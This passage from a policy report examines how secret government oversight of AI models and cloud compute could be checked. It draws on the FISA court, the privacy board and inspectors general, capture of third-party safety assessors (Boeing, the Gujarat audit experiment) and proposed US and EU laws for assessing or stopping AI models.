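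Judging the requests would be harder. Bank messages all have the same fields for sender, recipient and amount, so an overseer mainly has to check whether the evidence ties a particular name to terrorism. Chip counts and hours of use are nearly as simple, but they don't show whether a training run is dangerous. A description detailed enough to show this could expose trade secrets, such as the model's design or training method. The overseer would learn them too, and many people with the expertise to judge such a request work for AI companies or might later join one.

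A law could therefore let an overseer approve requests for billing totals by applying a fixed threshold of computing power, but require a court order for technical descriptions, which would have to stay on the company's premises.

Copying all cloud customer records into a government database would be harder to justify than copying bank transfer records. The Treasury searches for unknown contacts among millions of account holders, whereas cloud companies already know their few largest customers, and officials can ask about them by name. The exception is catching developers who split a project between cloud companies, which requires comparing customers' total usage but not the details of their work.

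Overseers appointed by cloud companies would also be less neutral than SWIFT's. SWIFT has little stake in which account holder the Treasury investigates, whereas the big cloud companies have invested in some of their customers and compete with others. An overseer chosen by Amazon might scrutinise requests about Anthropic more closely than requests about OpenAI.

Foreign customers would struggle to get the protection Europe negotiated. Moving SWIFT's records to Europe put them beyond American subpoenas, but the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American cloud companies to obey valid orders for data even if they store it abroad. A foreign government would need other leverage, such as threatening to restrict those companies' access to its market. American customers have no foreign government to bargain for them, so they would depend on Congress to create the overseers and keep them independent.

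## Oversight in secret: the US surveillance court and privacy board

Congress created a surveillance court and a privacy board to oversee American intelligence agencies. Both do much of their work in secret because the surveillance they check is secret. Officials who review AI models or search cloud companies' records would want similar secrecy, so the long record of these two bodies helps show whether secret oversight can restrain a secret power. They have exposed serious violations, though often only after several years. In January 2025 President Trump left the privacy board with too few members to act.

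### The court, the board and the inspectors general

Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after a Senate investigation found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and anti-war protesters. Eleven federal judges sit on it. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes two quite different jobs the judges do.

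When the government applies to wiretap a particular person in the United States or an American abroad, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power, which can include a terrorist group. In 2025 the court issued 278 orders on such applications, concerning about 606 targets.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, covers foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. The judges approve once a year the kinds of intelligence that agencies may seek and their rules for choosing targets, storing messages and searching them. The agencies then pick the targets themselves, about 350,000 in 2025, and require the companies to hand over the messages. Nearly everyone under surveillance is therefore targeted without a judge reviewing the individual choice.

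Normally the judges hear only the government, because a target who knew about an application could avoid the surveillance. A company that receives a demand can challenge it. In 2015 Congress told the court to keep a list of outside advisers with security clearances, and to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge decides the case doesn't need one. An adviser can argue for privacy but has no right to appeal.

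The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studies counterterrorism programmes. It has five seats, and no more than three members may come from the same party. Each large government department also has an inspector general, an internal investigator who reports to both the head of the department and Congress.

| | Surveillance court | Privacy board | Justice Department inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
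| Who chooses them | The Chief Justice, from sitting federal judges | The President, with Senate approval | The President, with Senate approval |
| Who can remove them | Nobody in the executive branch | The President, though two former members dispute this in court | The President, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| What they see | Applications and reports of violations | Classified files and officials, across agencies | The department's own files and staff |
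| What they can do | Refuse, limit or end surveillance | Report and recommend | Report and recommend |

### Phone records in bulk

From May 2006, the court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of a large share of Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could search only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism.

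In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule from the start. Every day it compared new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton ordered the agency to get the court's permission for each search, a restriction that lasted about six months. Walton could stop the practice at once, but no judge had known about it for more than two and a half years.

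The court was also slow to examine whether the programme was legal. It kept renewing the programme without a written opinion explaining how the law allowed it. A judge first wrote such an opinion in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders.

The privacy board reviewed the programme after the leak and reported in January 2014, more than seven years after the first order. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of the five members concluded that the programme was unlawful and should end, and the other two published dissents. The board couldn't enforce its view, and the NSA kept collecting records until November 2015, when a new law took effect. The law left the records with the telephone companies and let the agency request particular ones. Researchers now propose a similar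 arrangement for cloud companies.

### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI got an order to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. The court renewed the order three times, and a different judge signed each of the four orders.

In December 2019, more than three years after the first order, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. For example, the FBI left out that Page had earlier told another American agency about some of his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer altered an email to deny Page's relationship with that agency, and later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but he considered its explanations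 for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department conceded that it had lacked sufficient grounds for the last two orders.

The judges could hardly have caught this, because the applications looked complete. Horowitz's staff caught it by reading the FBI's own files and questioning its agents.

Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI must keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. In 2021 his auditors reported more than 400 failures to follow this procedure in a sample of 29 applications. They also found that the file was missing, destroyed or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications approved since 2015. The department considered only four of the errors material, so most were probably careless, but a judge who hears only the government's side has little to rely on except the government's care in preparing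 the application.

The court ordered the FBI to reform its procedures. It also barred staff under disciplinary or criminal review over their surveillance applications from working on new ones. A 2024 law now requires officials to certify that each application is accurate and to include any evidence they know of in the target's favour. It also generally requires the same judge to hear every request to extend surveillance of an American.

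### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 allows agencies to target only foreigners, but they also collect the messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. In 2025, the FBI held material from about 3% of targets. It can search this material for an American's name or email address without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

The court ruled in October 2018 that the FBI's search rules did not adequately protect Americans. It cited, among other examples, a 2017 search using more than 70,000 identifiers of people with access to FBI buildings and systems. The government appealed, lost, and tightened the rules in 2019.

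Improper searches continued. A ruling by Judge Rudolph Contreras in April 2022, published a year later, described about 278,000 of them. FBI staff had looked up crime victims, people arrested at protests over the murder of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, one employee ran 23,132 searches on Americans with no reason to expect that they would return foreign intelligence. The Post Millennial's *FBI misused digital surveillance tool almost 300,000 times on Jan 6 suspects* quotes Contreras calling the problems "persistent and widespread". He warned that he might cut the number of FBI staff with access, but approved the programme for another year.

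Justice Department lawyers had found many of these searches while auditing the FBI and reported them to the court, often late. According to *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes*, by the privacy group EPIC, an inspector general's report found that FBI lawyers and the department's overseers disagreed about the basic standard for a search, and that poor communication between them substantially delayed reports of violations to the court.

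Congress did not act until April 2024, five and a half years after the first ruling. FBI staff must now write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American. The law bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime, and the Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days. Recorded searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. More than half of the drop came before the law passed, so the FBI's own earlier changes and pressure from the court probably caused much of it.

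In October 2025 the inspector general's office reported that the widespread improper searching appeared to have ended. It based this on reviews by the FBI and the Justice Department, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

Those reviews may have missed a category of searches. Agencies have tools that filter collected messages for people who communicated with a foreign target. The Justice Department shut down one such tool that the FBI used in 2024. According to press reports summarized by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, the court found in March 2026 that the FBI had been using another such tool and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the FBI failed to track all its searches for Americans in 2024 and 2025, so nobody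 knows the true totals.

The March ruling is secret. The public learned of it from a *New York Times* report on 9 April, according to The American Prospect (2026). The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days. The 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review whether they can release a ruling that contains a significant interpretation of the law. If this ruling qualifies, that deadline passed in September. The government had not published it by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net.

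### Whether the court is a rubber stamp

From 1979 to 2012, the court approved more than 33,900 surveillance applications and rejected 11. Critics take this as proof that the judges approve whatever they receive.

Defenders of the court answer that the judges' work happens before the formal decision. The government usually submits a draft, the court's lawyers question it, and officials correct or withdraw a weak application. In 2013 Walton, by then the court's presiding judge, had the court's staff count these changes for three months. They found 24.4% of applications had changed substantially because of the court's questions or decisions.

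In 2025 the public could follow one of these exchanges. Congress had extended Section 702 to intelligence about international drug trafficking, and the government asked the court to approve rules for collecting it. The court refused on 20 February because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter standard that applies to information about Americans. Officials rewrote the rules, and the court approved them on 9 April. The court had also rejected an FBI application in January because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place it wanted to monitor.

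The low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that the judges are careless. But questioning a draft can only correct faults visible in it, and the worst faults in the Page applications were the FBI's omissions of relevant facts.

Internal reporting makes up for some of this. Agencies must tell the court and Congress about every violation they identify. Government lawyers told the court about the NSA's alert list and many of the improper FBI searches. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) calls Section 702 the "most overseen" of the country's foreign intelligence tools. According to the government fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, the FBI refers possible intentional misconduct to its Inspection Division and reports to Congress every year on its compliance.

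However, an agency reports only what it recognises as a violation. The Brennan Center believes that the Justice Department approved the FBI's second filtering tool. If so, the department's lawyers would have seen nothing to report. People under surveillance can seldom report violations themselves. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal cases that it intended to use certain information from FISA surveillance.

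If officials secretly read a cloud customer's records, that customer would be in much the same position as Page, and would need both a judge to review the agency's request and an investigator with access to the agency's own files.

### Removing the overseers

In January 2025 Trump removed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the privacy board, without giving a cause. The chair was already due to leave, leaving only the Republican Beth Williams. Without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Its unfinished work included a report on facial recognition at airports, as described in JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

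Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general that month without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires, though he kept Horowitz. A judge later held that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, and in May Judge Walton ruled in his *Memorandum Opinion* that their removals were unlawful. The statute doesn't say when a President may dismiss a member, but Walton inferred a limit from the board's purpose, because the board could not oversee the executive branch independently if the President could dismiss its members at will.

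On 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended his order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the court reasoned that board members are senior officers, whom the President can generally remove at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise, and that this statute does not. The appeal was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the judges to side with the two members.

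The Supreme Court has since strengthened the President's position. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it ruled 6–3 that Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, despite a law that allowed dismissal only for cause. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from being dismissed without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the President's power must be removable to stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

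Roberts's argument is strong for an agency that gives orders to companies, such as an AI regulator that could switch off models, because voters cannot remove the agency's leaders directly. It is weaker for a watchdog, whose job is to tell Congress and the public what the President's agencies are doing wrong. A President who can dismiss the watchdog can avoid that criticism.

The ruling leaves some room for watchdogs. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that some offices, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, do not carry executive power. The privacy board gives no orders, so its supporters can argue that it exercises no executive power. But it advises the President, and the D.C.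 Circuit's main objection was that its statute contains no clear limit on removal. Congress could add one, and the courts would then have to decide whether *Slaughter* allows it.

Another way to protect an overseer is to let a separate body decide on dismissals. Congress did this for the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the arrangement on 10 November 2026. Judge Pillard (2026) explained in *Abramowitz v. Lake* that the leaders of the broadcaster's parent agency could not fire the director without an advisory board's approval. A similar rule could stop the head of an AI agency from dismissing its inspector, but it would protect the inspector less well from a President who could replace that body's members.

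The surveillance court is much safer than the privacy board, since no President can dismiss a federal judge. Its weakness is that the Chief Justice chooses all its members without anyone else's approval.

The privacy board has continued to publish reports. In September 2025 it reported that intelligence agencies had successfully updated their policies to meet a 2022 order on privacy. Its April 2026 staff report on Section 702 lists Williams as the board's only member (PCLOB, 2026). These reports may be accurate, but readers can no longer see whether members from the other party agree, as they could in 2014, when the public could read the dissents alongside the majority's case against the phone records programme.

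### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 expired for the first time on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected an extension. Democrats refused to support one while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting Director of National Intelligence, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). Distrust of the person who would hold the power therefore contributed to the lapse, even though the government attributes more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing to information collected under Section 702.

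Collection still continues. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court's existing approvals stay in force until they expire, and that companies must still comply. The Brennan Center calculates that the approvals will expire on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target. The court issued 278 such orders in 2025, so the government could not realistically get 350,000.

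Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to find other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could avoid the yearly review by judges that Section 702 required.

Other supporters hoped to renew the law by attaching it to the annual defence bill, although negotiators had not settled this by 18 November. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to act before January. He expects a very different law if the decision waits for the new Congress, in which Democrats will have more power, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill. They want agencies to get a court order before searching for Americans' messages, a change that would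 not benefit foreigners.

The outcome also matters for data centres, because the 2024 law extended Section 702 to service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. Many companies that run AI hardware fit that description. One bill in Congress would renew Section 702 unchanged, and another would narrow the definition of a service provider and require a warrant to search the collected communications for Americans.

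## Independent safety assessors and how they can be captured

The surveillance court missed the errors in the Carter Page applications because its judges saw only what the FBI showed them. A court reviewing an order against an AI model would have a similar problem if all its evidence came from the officials who issued the order and the company fighting it. An assessor, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or audits safety measures, could give the court independent evidence. In 2026 four American states passed laws about such organisations, and a bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire one. But an assessor needs a developer's cooperation and usually its money, and it may also need a government licence, so both the developer and the government can put pressure on it.

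### What an assessor could add

Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for AI companies, which pay far more than governments do. A private assessor can compete with those salaries more easily than a ministry can, and a nonprofit one may attract researchers who would not work for a security agency. Hadfield and Clark (2023) note in *Regulatory Markets* that developers already use outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

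Assessors could also save time in an emergency. When Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, an assessor that had worked with Anthropic for months would already have had access to the model and known its safeguards.

A technical finding limits what officials can plausibly claim. A minister can call a company a threat without giving evidence, but can't easily say its model failed a test if a signed report shows it passed and another laboratory can repeat the result. This protection is weak if officials are free to ignore the report, as may have happened with the government's own tests of Fable 5. A law could require officials to rely on the assessor's finding or explain in writing why they disagree.

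### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn broad goals into workable tests. Industry standards bodies have that skill, but unelected engineers then settle questions of values, such as what counts as a biased algorithm. The public often can't read the resulting standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards, under a licence that prohibited them from sharing the text.

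Their proposal divides the work:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. The government requires developers to hire a licensed regulator, but lets them choose one and switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the developer and can impose penalties.
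5. The government audits the private regulators' results and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fall short.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a group of experts on biological weapons would license companies that attack models to find their weaknesses. An applicant would have to show that its methods give high confidence that a model won't help terrorists make certain toxins. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of paying customers to draw investment into better testing methods, which they doubt governments would develop themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is based partly on their proposal, adds that AI agents could let small teams do much more of this work.

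In theory, private regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on leniency, because each must achieve the same outcome to keep its licence. This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count car accidents, but no terrorist attack with an AI-designed toxin has ever happened, so experts would have to judge the testing methods instead. The government would then need much of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

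Hadfield and Clark acknowledge most of these risks. A private regulator may help its clients cheat, and a market with only two or three developers may be too small for several regulators to compete. They cite the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies selling the investments paid for the ratings. The agencies also had protection from lawsuits and no formal government oversight. Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government could more easily supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. That advantage disappears for frontier models, because only about five companies develop them.

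### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

The American laws and bills mostly call these assessors "independent verification organisations". They differ greatly in how much they require.

| Law or bill | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia SB 384 | Signed 13 April 2026 | A state commission studies the idea |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in 2026 | The state runs a pilot programme |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Large developers must hire an independent auditor |
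| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | The state approves verification organisations, but nobody has to hire one |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier |

In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's law as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. The auditor must be independent and experienced, and the developer must provide all the necessary materials. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement comes later.

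California's scheme is voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approval. A verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but the fees can't depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that California also created a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

An early draft would have rewarded developers for taking part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. This would have made certificates valuable and drawn developers to lenient certifiers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This protects victims better but gives developers less reason to volunteer.

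The two smaller schemes are experiments. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes verification organisations, reports that Virginia's legislature passed its study by 84–14 and 40–0. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) describes Connecticut's pilot, which will test whether third parties can verify compliance with the law. Another bill proposed a similar pilot with at most five approved organisations, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

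The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. Its sponsors include Republicans and a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Because a company could pass this audit with a weak plan, developers that spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether the plan itself is good enough.

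At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

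The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit probably couldn't get insurance for this work. But the rating agencies had legal protection too, and a verifier that risks only its licence has less reason to be careful than one that could also lose a lawsuit.

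Supporters and critics disagree about whether private assessors are ready. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for drawing on specialists' expertise and competition, and for limiting government intervention to imminent catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for this work doesn't exist yet. It proposes that the government do the first assessments, gradually hand the work to private assessors, and always keep the authority to act when they fail.

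### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a larger role for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and certify private assessors, who would examine developers periodically. Developers would also hire an auditor every year. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

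Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint line by line in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan objects that a mandatory evaluation with no power to block a release is closer to advice. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could still face lawsuits over severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo one. The deadline adds to the problem, because the busier CAISI is, the more models would be released unchecked. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

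OpenAI's design keeps a single official from deciding what the public may use, and Khan accepts that this has value. A law could preserve some of that benefit by letting CAISI publish its finding while someone else decides whether to block the model. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block a model that fails its tests.

Khan also asks why the United States should build a new private assessment industry to examine about five developers. The federal programme that approves cloud services uses private assessors because there are too many services for officials to check. With so few AI developers, government testers could probably start sooner. They also already work close to the classified information that some tests need, and they would not depend on developers' fees. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors may make sense if the number of models grows.

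The choice of test matters whoever does the testing. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with developers, partly using measurements the developers supply. Khan warns that a "neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." Officials can't avoid taking advice from industry when most of the experts work there, but they can publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision themselves.

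### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

Advocates of AI testing often cite aviation, where a manufacturer can't sell a new aircraft design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. In 2009, Boeing joined a system under which it chose and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

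Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s, and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised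 employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and assign them advisers within the agency. Manufacturers now face penalties for interfering with the employees' work or hiding important information about safety-critical systems. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical new feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The reform helped but didn't remove the conflict of interest. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay and the order of layoffs.

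Boeing's certifiers were its own employees, so the closest AI equivalent is a developer that tests its own models. An outside assessor would at least have a different employer. But the FAA had also delegated so much that it no longer understood an important part of the aircraft. That could happen just as easily with outside assessors. Hadfield and Clark attribute the failure partly to underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had repeatedly criticised before the crashes.

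Delegation can coexist with a good safety record. Between February 2009 and April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a US airline, although manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout that time. But aviation regulators could check that work against decades of crash data and established engineering standards, neither of which AI regulators have.

### The Gujarat experiment

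The best evidence on how to keep an auditor honest comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

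The researchers worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the measurements.
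4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new rules than when factories hired them, which suggests that better incentives mattered more than finding better auditors.

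The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to make a factory in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58% of the others. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the first three began together. It also relied on a regulator that could punish heavy polluters. Honest reports might have achieved little if the factories had known nobody would act on them.

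### The same remedies with five developers

Dependence on a single client is a much greater problem in AI than in factory auditing. If three assessors shared five developers equally, each would have fewer than two clients on average, and losing one would cost it 60% of its income from this work. An auditor with 20 factories would lose only 5% by losing one.

It would help most if the government collected a levy from developers and paid the assessors from it, an arrangement that works with any number of companies. The FRONTIER Act and California's law instead let developers pay verifiers directly. California bans fees that depend on the result, which stops the crudest form of bribery, but a developer can still reward a lenient verifier by hiring it again.

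Random assignment would be weaker than in Gujarat. With three assessors, a developer could get to know them all, and conflicts of interest might rule out one or two. Frequent changes would also be expensive, since a new assessor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and they would expose trade secrets to more people. Drawing a new assessor by lot every three years would be more practical, and would still prevent a developer from choosing its own assessor or dismissing one for a bad report.

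Repeat checks would work well for some findings. Five developers with two reports a year would produce only ten reports, too few to learn much from sampling whole reports at random. But each report could contain hundreds of test results, and CAISI or a rival assessor could repeat some of them. Khan notes that running such tests takes much less computing power than training a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. Making some of these checks random and compulsory would bring the bill closer to the Gujarat system.

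Paying for accuracy is the hardest remedy to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, the engineers could measure the same chimney again. A second team can check whether a model writes working attack code, but no test can settle the FRONTIER Act's central question of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest experts could disagree about that even with identical test results. A bonus should therefore depend only on results that others can reproduce.

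Competition between assessors may not help much either. Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will expose rivals who cheat, but also warn about collusion. Three small organisations whose staff come from the same companies, and may later want jobs there, could easily decide to leave one another alone. Government testers who planned to return to industry would have the same temptation, so Khan wants conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before they change jobs.

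### Pressure from the government

Most safeguards for assessors deal only with pressure from industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", and Congress's auditors would report on the same question every year. Neither requirement covers independence from the Commerce Department, which licenses verifiers.

Department officials who disliked the law could delay it by licensing nobody, because the largest developers' duty to hire a verifier begins only after the department has licensed one with room for a client. They could also threaten to revoke an existing licence. The grounds for revoking one include methods that new technology has made obsolete, and AI changes so fast that this could apply to almost any assessor. California's grounds include conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an organisation's integrity, objectivity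 or competence.

A government can also put pressure on assessors by means other than their licences. It could deny their staff the security clearances they need for some tests, a problem the EU's overseer at the US Treasury had for a time. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI give grants to new assessors, and an assessor that depends on grants may hesitate to contradict the agency that awards them.

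Officials might want a harsh report on a company that had criticised them, or a mild one on a company they liked. The bill makes harsh reports safer for the verifier, because it can lose its licence for approving a model with inadequate protection, but no similar ground covers rejecting a safe one. This may be reasonable when the danger is a catastrophe. Developers' power to choose their verifiers encourages mild reports, which may partly offset the pressure to be harsh. It doesn't when the government favours the company, because both the client and the licensing authority would want a mild report.

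Khan's alternative, using government testers, removes the client's influence but increases the state's. CAISI belongs to the department whose Secretary signed the June order against Anthropic. Its staff could find it harder than a private organisation's staff would to publish a result that embarrassed him.

Some remedies for industry pressure also help against pressure from officials. A fee fixed in advance prevents officials from cutting the funding of an assessor that displeases them, and an outside team that repeats a test can expose a false failure as well as a false pass. An assessor facing the loss of its licence should also get written reasons and a quick hearing before someone outside the department. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels on licences, but they only advise.

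Sending the reports to more than one government would also help. The bill allows state attorneys general, who don't answer to the President, to sign up for them, so the department would find it harder to hide a warning about a favoured company. Hadfield and Clark imagine assessors licensed by several countries or states. An assessor that lost its American licence could then keep working elsewhere, although it would still need a developer to give it access to the model.

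## Laws that would let a government stop an AI model

An assessor that finds a dangerous model can report it but can't take it offline. Congress has never passed a law written to let the government do that, and in June the Commerce Department had to improvise with export controls. Three American proposals would give the government that power in very different ways, and the EU already has a law that provides it.

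The Ban Superintelligence Act would require companies to get a permit before working on advanced AI. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. A draft bill by Anthropic would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

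| | Ban Superintelligence Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in Congress | Bill in Congress | Draft shown to some members of Congress | In force |
| Who decides | Secretary of a new AI department | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | European Commission |
| Standard | Whatever the secretary defines as "advanced" AI needs a permit | A "covered incident" has occurred | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | "Necessary and appropriate" |
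| Company's say beforehand | Permit application | None required | Court case | Usually at least 10 working days to respond |
| Appeal | Ordinary administrative law, unless the bill changes it | The Secretary, or the D.C. Circuit | Higher courts | EU courts |
| Heaviest penalty | 20 years in prison, or the end of the company | $20 million a day | Contempt of court for defying the order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

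### Permits from a Department of Artificial Intelligence

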